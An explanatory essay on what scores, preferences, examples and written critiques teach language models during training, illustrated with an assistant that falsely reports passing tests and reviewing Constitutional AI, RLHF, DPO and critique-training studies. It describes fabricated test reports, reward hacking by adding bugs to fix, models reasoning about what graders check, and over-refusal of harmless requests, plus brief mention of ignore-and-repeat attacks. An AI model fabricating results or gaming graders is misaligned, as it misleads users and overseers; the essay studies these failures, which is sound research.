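People also learn about an authority from the punishments it imposes. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, showed 358 people stories about invented societies in which an authority catches someone "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of that person's "jats". The words were made up so that nobody would already have an opinion about daxing. Participants generally judged an act to be more wrong if the authority punished it. The effect was only about half as large when participants read that the authority did not particularly care about justice. When they already knew that an act was harmless, punishment did little to change their minds about it, and they concluded instead that the authority was biased against the person punished.

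Radkani and colleagues explain these judgments with a model much like the signal-reading learner, except that it also infers the authority's motives. It finds the combination of motives and how wrong the act was that would best explain the authority's choice. On this account, two people can observe the same punishment, reason equally well and draw opposite lessons because they started with different opinions of the authority.

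The participants in that study were onlookers, whereas Vel-Palumbo (2023), in *Making sense of punishment*, examined wrongdoers in four studies with 1,189 people. When the punisher communicated the punishment respectfully, wrongdoers were more likely to think the punisher wanted to repair their relationship with the group and less likely to think the punisher wanted to harm them. Learners interpret praise in a similar way. Ho and colleagues describe research by Meyer and others in which people took praise badly and criticism well if they believed the teacher knew their ability. Praise for an easy task suggests that the teacher did not expect much.

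### Parents who explain

Developmental psychologists have looked for effects of explanation across the whole of childhood. According to *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), researchers in the 1950s and 1960s tried to explain how children acquire values with the principles that had worked for rats and pigeons. They had some success reinforcing behavior such as altruism, but the field moved on to studying how children learn from observation and instruction.

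The psychologist Martin Hoffman, who began publishing on parental discipline in the 1960s, contrasted parents who mainly use threats, force or the loss of privileges with parents who explain how the child's act affected someone else, which he called "induction". Children whose parents use more induction tend to feel more guilt when they do wrong, and their behavior tends to depend less on fear of being caught. Hoffman thought this was because induction draws the child's attention to the other person's distress and the child's own part in causing it, while a threat draws attention to what will happen to the child. He also thought some pressure is often needed to make a child stop and listen, which is roughly the role Hampton gives to hard treatment.

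Much of this research is correlational. The same parents may explain things to a calm child and threaten a defiant one. Parents who explain may also differ from other parents in income, temperament or the genes they pass on. To separate these causes, researchers would have to assign parenting methods at random and wait years. Such experiments are much easier to run on language models.

One sign that people have internalized feedback is that they keep up the behavior after the feedback ends. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues give the example of Allen, whose mentor praises him for short, clear sentences. Allen keeps writing that way after the mentor stops reading his work, because he has come to find such sentences satisfying. A reward maximizer that continued to learn would drop the habit once the praise stopped, as an animal abandons a path where it no longer finds honey.

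We can't tell whether a released language model has internalized anything by checking whether its behavior persists without scores. Its weights no longer change, so whatever it learned from scores will persist either way.

### What carries over to training a model

None of these experiments shows that a language model reads feedback as people do. Ho and colleagues tested teachers, and any learner that read feedback as a signal did so because they had programmed it to. They infer that real children and dogs probably read feedback this way too, since human teaching would otherwise fail, but they did not test any children or dogs. They also did not tell participants that they were training an AI. Sarin and colleagues, like Mott and Solomon, mostly measured what people expect punishment to do.

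After pretraining on human text, a language model might well answer the questions in these studies as people do. Those answers would reflect the model's information about people, but its weights may respond to training quite differently. A person can discount a punishment from an authority she considers unfair, but the same score produces the same training update whether a careful or a careless grader chose it.

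The findings about human teachers are relevant to training because people design the scores and often assign them. Someone who grades a coding assistant may give it partial credit for every bug it fixes, to signal that it's on the right track. If training maximizes total credit, the assistant can score higher by adding new bugs and fixing those too. This loop would be reward hacking, earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Ho and colleagues report that even people who understand reinforcement learning commonly create such loops.

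Many graders give only one score to a whole reply, which removes this kind of loop. Ho and colleagues point out that when a learner makes only one choice, feedback as incentive can't be told apart from feedback as signal. But the grader's meaning can still get lost. A grader who gives 0.9 to the false report about the 48 tests means "good, you checked", but training makes similar reports more likely, including from an assistant that has checked nothing.

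A developer can respond by designing scores as incentives from the start, as the simulated teacher did when it gave reward only for reaching the house. The developer can also make the learner maximize only immediate feedback, which prevents loops, but Ho and colleagues note that this also prevents useful generalization to later actions. They are more optimistic about machines that treat human feedback as evidence of what the teacher wants, and people have found such machines easier to teach.

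RLHF combines this idea with the one it was meant to replace. Developers fit the reward model by treating human preferences as evidence of what people want, but they then train the language model to maximize the reward model's score, so it can learn to raise that score in ways the graders didn't intend.

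## What a score, a preference and an example do to a model's weights

Training can convey a grader's meaning only through what enters the training formula. In the formulas, $x$ is the prompt, such as the request to fix the payroll program and run its tests, and $y$ is the reply, a sequence of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$. The letter $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with those weights answers $x$ with $y$.

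The model first gives each possible next token a number called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

$p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. With only two options, the probability of the first depends only on the difference between the logits, $d = z_1 - z_2$. It equals $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, which is 0.5 when $d$ is 0 and approaches 1 as $d$ grows.

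### Training on an example

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the following loss, which *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on software for training models, gives in similar notation:

$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$

The symbol $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before $y_t$, and log is the natural logarithm. A token the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, while one it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training changes the weights to make the example's tokens more probable.

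Suppose the developer's example reads "I have not run the tests, and you are about to release the program." The second half gives a reason, but it enters the loss as tokens to reproduce, just like the first half. Its position still matters. In this order, training makes the reason more likely after the admission, and a model could learn that as a way to round off a reply. If the reason came first, it would be part of $y_{<t}$ when the model predicts the admission, so training would make the admission more likely as a continuation of that reason.

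### Training on a score

Reinforcement learning tries to raise the average of the grader's scores $R(x,y)$, written $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts and over the replies the model gives. The standard method is called the policy gradient:

$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[(R(x,y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for a list of slopes, one for each weight, which together give the direction that most quickly raises the quantity written after the symbol. The formula multiplies the direction that would make a reply more probable by the reply's score minus a baseline $b$, often an average score. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that raw scores fluctuate widely and make training unstable, and that a baseline reduces this noise without changing the average direction.

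Suppose the assistant has only two possible replies, the false report that all 48 tests pass and an admission that it has not run them. It gives the false report with probability $p = 0.8$, so $d = \log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. The false report scores 0 and the admission scores 1, which makes the average score $J = 1 - p = 0.2$. If $d$ is the only number that training can change, the slope is

$\partial J / \partial d = -p(1-p) = -0.8 \times 0.2 = -0.16$

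A step of size 5 lowers $d$ by 5 × 0.16 = 0.8, to about 0.59. The probability of a false report falls to $\sigma(0.59) \approx 0.64$. Real training takes much smaller steps and spreads them over billions of weights.

In practice, training estimates the slope from the replies the model happens to give:

| Reply | Probability | Score | Push on $d$, no baseline | Push on $d$, baseline 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
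| False report | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Admission | 0.2 | 1 | −0.80 | −0.64 |
| Average | | 0.2 | −0.16 | −0.16 |

A score of 0 changes the weights only if there is a baseline, and it works as a penalty only because other replies score higher. A score of 0.1 for the false report would make that report more likely if the baseline were 0.05. A low score therefore doesn't reliably convey disapproval, let alone a reason for it.

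Supervised fine-tuning on a written example of the admission has a much larger effect here. It would push $d$ down by 0.8 per unit of step size instead of 0.16, because the slope of its loss is $p$. The gap widens as admissions get rarer. If the assistant admitted the problem only once in a thousand replies, the example would push $d$ down by 0.999, while scores would push it down by about 0.001 on average. Scores can only strengthen an admission that the model sometimes makes on its own.

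### One update for many reasons

This calculation does not depend on why the false report scored 0. The grader may have objected to the dishonesty, found the tone too breezy, or wanted a longer reply. In each case $R$ is 0, the slope is −0.16 and the probability falls to 0.64.

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of two critiques that might both become a score of 0.8. One is that a response is redundant but correct, and the other is that it is compact but full of typos. They add that a language model that grades responses often writes out its reasoning, but developers typically discard that text and keep the number.

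Many scored replies can together reveal more than one can, but only if they differ in the right ways. Suppose that in training every false report has two features, a claim that the log does not support and a breezy tone, and that admissions have neither. Let

$d = 1.39 + a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2$

The weights $w_1$ (for the unsupported claim) and $w_2$ (for the tone) start at 0 and change during training. The fixed numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$ measure how strongly the model already registers each feature. The slope for each weight is $-p(1-p)$ times its $a$, so each feature's contribution to the fall in $d$ is proportional to $a^2$.

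Suppose the model represents tone three times as strongly as missing support, so $a_1 = 1$ for missing support and $a_2 = 3$ for tone. Training that lowers $d$ by 6 in total cuts false reports to 1%, but tone accounts for 5.4 of the 6 and the unsupported claim for only 0.6. If a user then asks for plain, sober reports, the false report is no longer breezy, so $d = 1.39 - 0.6 = 0.79$ and the assistant fabricates 69% of the time. If $a_1$ had been 3 and $a_2$ had been 1, the same scores would have led to the same 1% in training and to about 2% on sober reports.

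The two features always occurred together in the training data, so no score favors one outcome over the other. The difference comes entirely from what the model had learned before the scoring began.

Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022), an essay on reinforcement learning, describes an experiment with a similar result. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels of the video game CoinRun that always had a coin at the right-hand end, and rewarded it for reaching the coin. When the coin was on the left, the agent still ran right.

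### How a correction spreads to other prompts

A real model has no two tidy numbers like $a_1$ and $a_2$, but researchers can write down their counterpart. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a formula for how one small training step on prompt $x$ changes the model's answer to a different prompt $x'$:

$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y)$

The number $\eta$ is the step size, and $G$ is the slope of the loss at the prompt used in training. $K$ measures how much a weight change that affects the answer to $x$ also affects the answer to $x'$. $A$ keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. The developer's correction enters through $G$, while $K$ depends on the model and the two prompts. So a correction about payroll tests will change how the assistant reports a temperature in a chemistry experiment only if the model already processes the two situations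 similarly.

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derives a version for reinforcement learning, in which the score multiplies each reply's influence. Tomihari also splits $K$ into two parts, one of which compares the internal features the model computes for two pieces of text. In two small models, these features pointed in much the same direction even for different prompts and answers, with an average similarity of 0.61 in one and 0.66 in the other, where 1 means identical directions. So this part of an update mostly makes the rewarded token more likely whatever the context. The other part, which depends on how the weights produce those features, can make the update's effect differ between contexts.

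The model's existing tendencies also determine what replaces a reply that training discourages. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, show that a penalty raises the logits of the other options in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose the assistant gives the false report 80% of the time, an evasive "everything should work now" 15% of the time and an honest admission 5% of the time. Penalizing the false report lowers its logit by 0.16 per unit of step size and raises the evasive reply's by 0.12 and the admission's by 0.04. After a step of size 5, the probabilities are about 52%, 39% and 9%. The false report falls further than before because each reply now has its own logit. Most of the probability the false report lost went to the evasion. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning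 in Language Models* (2026) proves that the probability a penalty removes goes mostly to the model's other dominant options.

Penalties alone can work well if the model's other likely answers are good. Zhu and colleagues trained a model on math problems by penalizing wrong answers without rewarding right ones. Its first-try accuracy on a standard test rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, close to the 76.6% reached by a common method that uses both rewards and penalties. The share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts stayed at 96.9%, so the penalties seem to have made it better at choosing among answers it could already produce. A penalty for fabricating test results would be as useful only if the assistant's next most likely reply were honest.

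### Training on a preference

To turn human preferences into scores, developers fit a reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, which has its own weights $\phi$. If graders preferred reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$, the loss is

$L_R(\phi) = -\log \sigma\left(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\right)$

averaged over all comparisons. If graders prefer the admission in nine comparisons out of ten, the best fit gives it a reward $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ higher than the false report's. Rewards of 2.2 and 0 fit exactly as well as −5 and −7.2. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that adding any amount to the rewards of all replies to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. So a grader who thinks both replies are unacceptable has no way to convey it by comparing them. Feinberg's condemnation is missing from the data even when the grader feels it strongly.

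Graders often record more than the developer trains on. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT models compared replies and also noted whether a reply made something up, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment. OpenAI trained the reward model only on the comparisons.

The developer then trains the language model to maximize

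$\mathbb{E}[r_\phi(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's replies have moved from the old one's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. The best possible solution multiplies each reply's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. With $\beta = 1$ and a reward difference of 2.2, the assistant's odds of 4 to 1 in favor of the false report become 4 to 9, so it would still fabricate 31% of the time after perfect training. A smaller $\beta$ would lower that figure, but would also let the model drift further toward replies that the reward model scores wrongly.

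Rafailov and colleagues use this solution to do without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons themselves:

$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\right)$

Here $h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ measures how much more or less probable reply $y$ has become since this stage of training began. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains relative to the rejected one, and the update is strongest for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Like a score, the loss does not include the grader's reason.

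The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". They explain that the update follows the difference between the model's representations of "No" and "Never", so their shared negative meaning can largely cancel out. In a larger test, they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two replies the model represented most similarly prevented the drop.

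Pairs of answers that differ in only one respect may be among the most likely to backfire when training a model with DPO, even though a human teacher might well use such a pair to make a point clear to a student.

### Whether a model is told its score

Ringer argues that a model trained by the ordinary policy gradient never gets reward, and so objects to the common claim that a model fabricates results "to get reward". In the policy gradient formula, $R$ multiplies the update and is part of neither the prompt $x$ nor the reply $y$. Ringer compares the process to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding from those that do, without ever giving any of them a biscuit. After many generations, the dogs sit on command.

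On this account, reward selects among a model's behaviors rather than giving it an incentive. A model can come to make false reports often without wanting high scores, if graders sometimes approve such reports by mistake and training then makes them more likely. The account also counts against treating a low score as a message to the model, since a message has to reach its addressee.

In the discussion of *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, one reader objected that a dog's biscuit ends up in its stomach, while signals from its tongue and nose change its brain, much as a score changes a network. Human learning presumably works partly in this way too. But a person who is scolded usually remembers it and can think about it later, whereas a model in training carries nothing from one task to the next except its altered weights. Another reader argued that CoinRun shows only that the training didn't pin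 down the intended goal, which would be a problem whether reward selects or motivates. That seems right, because the calculation with two features doesn't depend on how the learner experiences the score.

Ringer's claim also has exceptions. Ringer agrees that one type of model, the Decision Transformer, receives reward as part of its input. Some other methods train a second network to predict scores, and this network often shares weights with the model that acts. The writer Gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the same forum.

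The most important reply, for language models, is that they can often work out what a grader wants without being told the score. Their pretraining text includes descriptions of reinforcement learning, and a reasoning model can write "the grader will probably check the log" before it answers. That sentence is part of $y$, so training on the score changes its probability too. Suppose that 15% of the assistant's replies admit the problem after reasoning that the grader can read the log, 5% admit it after reasoning that the user will rely on the result, and 80% fabricate. Both kinds of admission score 1. By the same arithmetic as for the evasive reply, one step of size 5 raises the first kind to 39% and the second to 9%. Training has mainly strengthened the habit of thinking about the grader, even though every reply that scored well was honest.

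Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training might favor such a habit because it is useful in every task, so many different scores reinforce it. If so, a model could learn to aim for high scores even though its input never includes a score. It would be acting on its own guess about what the grader prefers, and it could make that guess without understanding why the grader prefers honest reports.

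### What the formulas leave to experiment

A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit per reply, so $k$ replies to a prompt provide at most $k$ bits (*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, 2026). A preference label is also a single bit (Song, Chen and colleagues, *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, 2026). A written reply used as a training example can contain far more information, but much of it is incidental, such as the greeting and the choice of words, and the supervised loss gives no special weight to the part that matters.

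Thousands of bits are enough to separate honesty from tone, if the developer includes false reports in a sober tone and admissions in a breezy one, and scores them correctly. Scores can therefore teach a model which feature counts without giving a reason. They can't do this for cases that graders can't tell apart. If no grader reads the log, true and false reports of passing tests get the same scores, and more scoring won't favor the true ones.

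A stated reason might help with such cases by changing the model before it is trained on the scores. In the two-feature example, a model that had learned from documents why unsupported claims harm users might register such claims more strongly, making $a_1$ larger. The same low scores would then reduce fabrication in sober reports as well as breezy ones. The formulas allow for this, but they don't predict whether, or by how much, a given text will change $a_1$ in a model with billions of weights.

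## Experiments that train on written criticism of single answers

Researchers who train on written criticism put it in different places in the training formula, some as input and others as text for the model to reproduce, so methods that sound similar train quite different things. In the best-known early method, the criticism isn't in the formula.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. When a user asked for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers asked the same model what was harmful in its answer, and its critique was that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. They then asked for a revision, which advised against the hacking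 for the same two reasons. They collected four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, guiding each critique with one of 16 written principles drawn at random.

For training, the researchers paired the original request with a revised answer and deleted everything in between, including the critique. In the notation of supervised fine-tuning, $x$ is the wifi question and $y$ is the revision. They trained a model fresh from pretraining on these pairs, rather than the model that had written the critiques, so it learned from the revised answers without seeing the criticism that led to them.

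The new hire can still learn a reason if the corrected report states it, as the revised wifi answer does. If a reason is in the critique but missing from the revision, it can influence training only by shaping what the revision says.

Bai and colleagues also checked whether they needed the critiques. They had models of several sizes revise their answers with and without writing a critique first, and used a separate preference model to score how harmless the revisions were. Small models did better with a critique. Large models scored about the same either way, though very slightly higher with a critique. Even the largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. So in large models, the improvement seems to have come mostly from the instruction to remove harmful content. The researchers kept the critiques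 partly because they may make the model's reasoning more transparent. But they compared only the revisions, so we don't know whether a large model trained on critiqued revisions would also have scored slightly better than one trained on direct revisions.

In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. Another model judges which better fits a principle, such as favoring what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say, and the probability it gives each answer becomes a preference label. The rest is ordinary RLHF, with these labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness.

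In one version, the judging model reasoned step by step before it chose. This pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and assistants trained on them gave more extreme answers, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. A reward model that fits a 60% preference exactly gives the preferred answer a reward only $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher. The judge's reasoning affected the assistant's training only through small reward differences like this one.

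Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels of harmfulness, and it nearly always explained its objections instead of dodging the question. But when the researchers trained it for too long, it began adding comforting boilerplate to its answers. For example, when someone asked whether white people are superior to other races, it told them, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

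### Learning to write the criticism

In *Gaining Wisdom from Setbacks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) put the criticism itself into the training data. They used Alpaca, a small instruction-following model that had no safety training.

First they prompted Alpaca to give bad answers by adding words such as "harmful, unethical and offensive", which raised its rate of harmful answers from 47% to 72%. Next they told Alpaca that its answer was potentially harmful and asked it to explain why. They removed this hint for training, so the model learned to reproduce the explanation from the request, the bad answer and a neutral instruction to assess the answer's quality. The training data also included good answers to 10,260 harmful requests and 52,000 ordinary ones. Whenever they used the trained model, they added a reminder to the prompt to be harmless, ethical and inoffensive.

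The table gives the share of harmless answers to 1,523 test requests on harmful topics. GPT-4 judged the answers, and people checked its judgments.

| Training | Harmless answers |
|---|---|
| None (original Alpaca) | 52.5% |
| Good answers only | 63.0% |
| RLHF | 64.1% |
| Revised answers, as in Constitutional AI | 62.6% |
| Sequences of answers with feedback (Chain of Hindsight) | 65.7% |
| Analyses of bad answers from the data set | 71.0% |
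| Analyses of Alpaca's own bad answers | 72.4% |
| The same, with GPT-3.5 writing the analyses | 74.1% |

A stronger teacher explains little of this. GPT-3.5's analyses added 1.7 points to what Alpaca achieved with its own.

The amount of text doesn't explain it either. When Chen and colleagues doubled the number of analyses, the rate fell from 72.4% to 71.2%. When they had Alpaca write its analyses without the hint that something was wrong, the rate was 63.3%, hardly better than training on good answers alone. Without the hint, Alpaca tends to miss the problem; for example, its entire analysis of an answer that gave out a private individual's home address was "The answer is correct."

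So the content of the criticism matters. But the analyses written with and without the hint differ in both their verdicts and their reasons. A model trained to write only "this answer is harmful" might have done just as well, but the experiment didn't include one.

The reminder in the prompt also makes the result harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues explain their result with Bayes' rule: a model that gets better at telling whether an answer is harmful also gets better at producing a harmless answer when asked for one. The first half is well supported. Alpaca could tell harmful from harmless answers with 54.5% accuracy, little better than chance. Training on good answers raised this to 54.9%, and training on the analyses raised it to 72.6%. The second half depends on the reminder, which asks for the harmless answer. None of the ablations removes the reminder, so the 72.4% is the result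 for a model that was prompted to behave well.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested ChatGLM, a model that already had safety training, against attacks in which the user tells the model to ignore a request and repeat something objectionable instead. The model resisted 68.4% of these attacks at first, 77.2% after training on good answers and 85.3% after training on analyses as well. After training on an example about harming the environment, it could refuse to repeat that causing chaos is desirable. The test had only 136 prompts, so the analyses beat good answers by about eleven prompts and Chain of Hindsight by about four.

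### Which words the model learns to produce

Chen and colleagues put the bad answer in the prompt and trained the model only on the analysis. Training on both would have made the bad answer more likely too.

Suppose a developer has a record of the payroll case that contains the user's request $x$, the false report $y$, a critique $c$ and a corrected report $y'$. The same record can train at least four different things:

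| Input | Text to reproduce | What becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| $x$, $y$ | $c$ | Criticizing a false report |
| $x$, $c$ | $y$ | Making a false report when the prompt contains this critique |
| $x$ | $y'$ | Making an honest report |
| $x$ | $y$, $c$, $y'$ | Making a false report, then criticizing and correcting it |

Training on the whole record, as in the last row, might teach an assistant to invent a test result, criticize itself for doing so, and then correct its answer. Anyone who read only the final message would think the assistant had done excellent work.

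Only the third row directly trains the behavior the developer wants. Constitutional AI uses that row without the critique. The first row can help only if the model uses some of the same internal features to judge a report as to write one, so that a change in how it judges carries over to how it writes. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this can happen.

Training on critiques can also make a model worse. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write critiques of answers to math problems, and its average score on five math benchmarks fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. The critiques it trained on were deliberately vague. GPT-5-nano wrote them under instructions to describe each answer using only adjectives and adverbs and never to mention where it went wrong. A typical one reads "Incoherent and incomplete. Random and unfocused." Luo and colleagues note that the same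 kind of training works well with detailed critiques. Practice at writing vague ones apparently didn't help the model find errors, and it seems to have damaged abilities the model already had.

### Answers written to fit a review

The same vague critiques were much more useful as input. In September 2025, Luo and colleagues proposed a method they call a feedback-conditional policy, based on the second row of the table.

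The model writes eight answers to each math problem, and GPT-5-nano reviews one correct answer and one incorrect one. The researchers place each review before the problem, between special markers, and train the model to reproduce the answer that received it. Bad answers stay in the data, but always after unfavorable reviews. To get a good answer to a new problem, the researchers place a favorable review before the problem. In a second stage, the model answers new problems under favorable reviews, GPT-5-nano reviews those answers, and the researchers continue training on the new pairs of reviews and answers.

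If the first stage works perfectly, the model ends up with

$\pi(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $p(c \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the reviewer would write $c$ about answer $y$. Take the assistant that makes a false report 80% of the time and an honest admission 20% of the time. Suppose a reviewer writes "accurate and honest" about nine in ten admissions and, having failed to read the log, about one in ten false reports. With that review in the prompt, false reports get a weight of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and admissions 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The assistant now fabricates 31% of the time.

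When graders preferred the admission nine times out of ten, perfect RLHF training with $\beta = 1$ also left the assistant fabricating 31% of the time. The results match because, as Luo and colleagues prove, answering under a fixed favorable review is the best solution to the RLHF objective with the logarithm of $p(c \mid x, y)$ as the reward. Here that reward is $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ higher for the admission, as before. Conditioning on a single phrase of praise therefore has the same effect as training on a score. The words can add something only when they vary. A user can then ask for an answer that is both honest and brief, even if no answer in the data was praised for both.

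The results fit this analysis. After both stages, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 38.7% on the math benchmarks, compared with 38.4% for GRPO, a common policy gradient method that used GPT-5-nano's numerical scores. GPT-5-nano went on to give the GRPO model's answers higher scores although they were no more accurate. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that their own method is less prone to reward hacking. But when their method's favorable reviews praised answers for being concise, the answers got shorter from round to round and training became unstable, until the researchers removed such reviews.

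The model's response to bad reviews is more relevant to blame. It solved 68.5% of a standard set of problems when a wholly favorable review came before them, but 17.1% when the review was wholly unfavorable. Before this training, it had solved 63.8%. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions scored between 76% and 78% whatever review it was told to expect, so the sensitivity to reviews came from Luo and colleagues' training.

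In one sense, this model clearly changes its behavior because of the content of a criticism, but the change is in the wrong direction for uptake. A person who hears that her work is incoherent is supposed to make it more coherent, whereas this model uses the review as a description of the work to produce. In the payroll example, suppose a reviewer writes "this misleads the user" about nine in ten false reports and one in ten admissions. An assistant trained this way would fabricate about 97% of the time when its prompt contained that rebuke.

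### Second attempts

In February 2026, Song and colleagues had a model respond to criticism in the ordinary way, by trying again. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempted a task, a much larger model with 235 billion parameters wrote a critique, and the small model made a second attempt with the critique in its context. The researchers mainly measured how well the small model did on its first attempt, because released models usually have to get things right without a critic.

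Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts mostly failed this test. The model got better at using criticism it was given, but its first attempts were usually about as good as they would have been after training without criticism. On puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, it solved 35% on the first attempt, compared with 37% after training on scores alone.

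Song and colleagues tried two remedies. In self-distillation, the model learns to produce its second attempt $y'$ when it sees only the original task $x$. Each update is

$(R(x, y') - b_0)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)$

where $b_0$ is the average score of the first attempts. The choice of baseline matters. Suppose the payroll assistant's first reports average 0.2 and every report it writes after a critique scores 1. Measured against the first attempts, each corrected report has an advantage of 0.8, and the model learns from it. Measured against other second attempts, as is usual, the advantage is 1 − 1 = 0, and the model learns nothing from criticism that always works.

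This is similar to the first phase of Constitutional AI, since the text the model trains on again leaves out the critique. But here the model learns from its own corrections throughout training, and the update makes corrections that score below the baseline less likely.

The other remedy, feedback prediction, adds the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)$ to ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains the model to write the critique of its own first attempt. Training of this kind ruined Luo and colleagues' math model, but these critiques identify specific errors, and the model keeps training on its answers at the same time.

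The small model solved 6% of the knights-and-knaves puzzles before training, 80% after self-distillation and 88% after feedback prediction. The gains were smaller on a set of competition-style math problems, where the model solved 53% after training on scores alone, 55% after self-distillation and 57% after feedback prediction.

Part of the explanation is that a model learns very little from scores when it almost never succeeds. Criticism can turn failures into successes much sooner. In some of Song and colleagues' examples, the model kept declaring every problem impossible to solve, and criticism got it to stop.

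To test whether the reasons mattered or only the second chance, the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence telling the model whether its answer was correct. With self-distillation, this worked clearly less well on both the puzzles and the math, so the model needed more than a verdict. But the larger model's critiques also included a good deal of information about how to solve the problem. A critique that identifies a mistake by explaining that the third step should have been a subtraction gives away part of the solution, and a worked solution of the same length might have helped as much or more. To separate criticism from tutoring, researchers could have the small model write its own critiques, as Chen and colleagues did with Alpaca, or have the larger model convey the same facts without criticizing anything.

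### Refusals with and without reasons

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) came closer to varying the reason alone. Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests with a stock apology followed by an explanation. Models trained this way also refuse harmless requests that sound alarming. When asked how to blow up a balloon, one of Kim and Kim's models said it could not provide information on anything that might cause harm or damage.

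The researchers took 256 such refusals and made three versions of each, one with only the stock statement, one with only the rationale, and one with both. Because the same 70-billion-parameter model prepared all three from the same originals, a stronger teacher can't explain differences between them. The researchers added 1,024 ordinary examples and trained four models with no earlier instruction training. The table shows how many harmless but alarming requests each model then answered properly.

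| Model | Statement only | Rationale only | Statement, then rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 65% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 76% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 68% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 71% | 47% |

None of these models complied with more than 6% of plainly harmful requests, though those trained on rationales alone tended to comply slightly more often on one of the two test sets.

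Adding a rationale after the refusal made discrimination slightly worse in three of the four models. The rationale seems to have helped only when it replaced the stock statement.

Kim and Kim also put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, and Llama's score fell from 65% to 45%, nearly as low as with the refusal statement. The phrase isn't a refusal, so the low scores must come largely from the fixed opening. If every safety example begins with the same words, a model can reduce its loss by producing them whenever a prompt contains a word like "shoot" or "kill", and the rest of the answer then follows from the opening. If an example instead starts with "Counterfeiting money is illegal", its first words already depend on what the user wants to do.

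To test this, the researchers kept the refusal statement only in the training answers to requests containing one word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, such as where to take a good photo, compared with 88% for the model that had seen no refusal statements. The two models scored the same or almost the same on questions with "drug", "kill" and "steal".

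Putting the reason before the verdict also helped, as the formula for supervised fine-tuning would suggest. Moving the refusal statement from the start of the answer to the end raised Llama's score from 40% to 56%, with nearly the same wording. This doesn't prove that the model used the reason to reach its verdict, because the move also removed the fixed opening.

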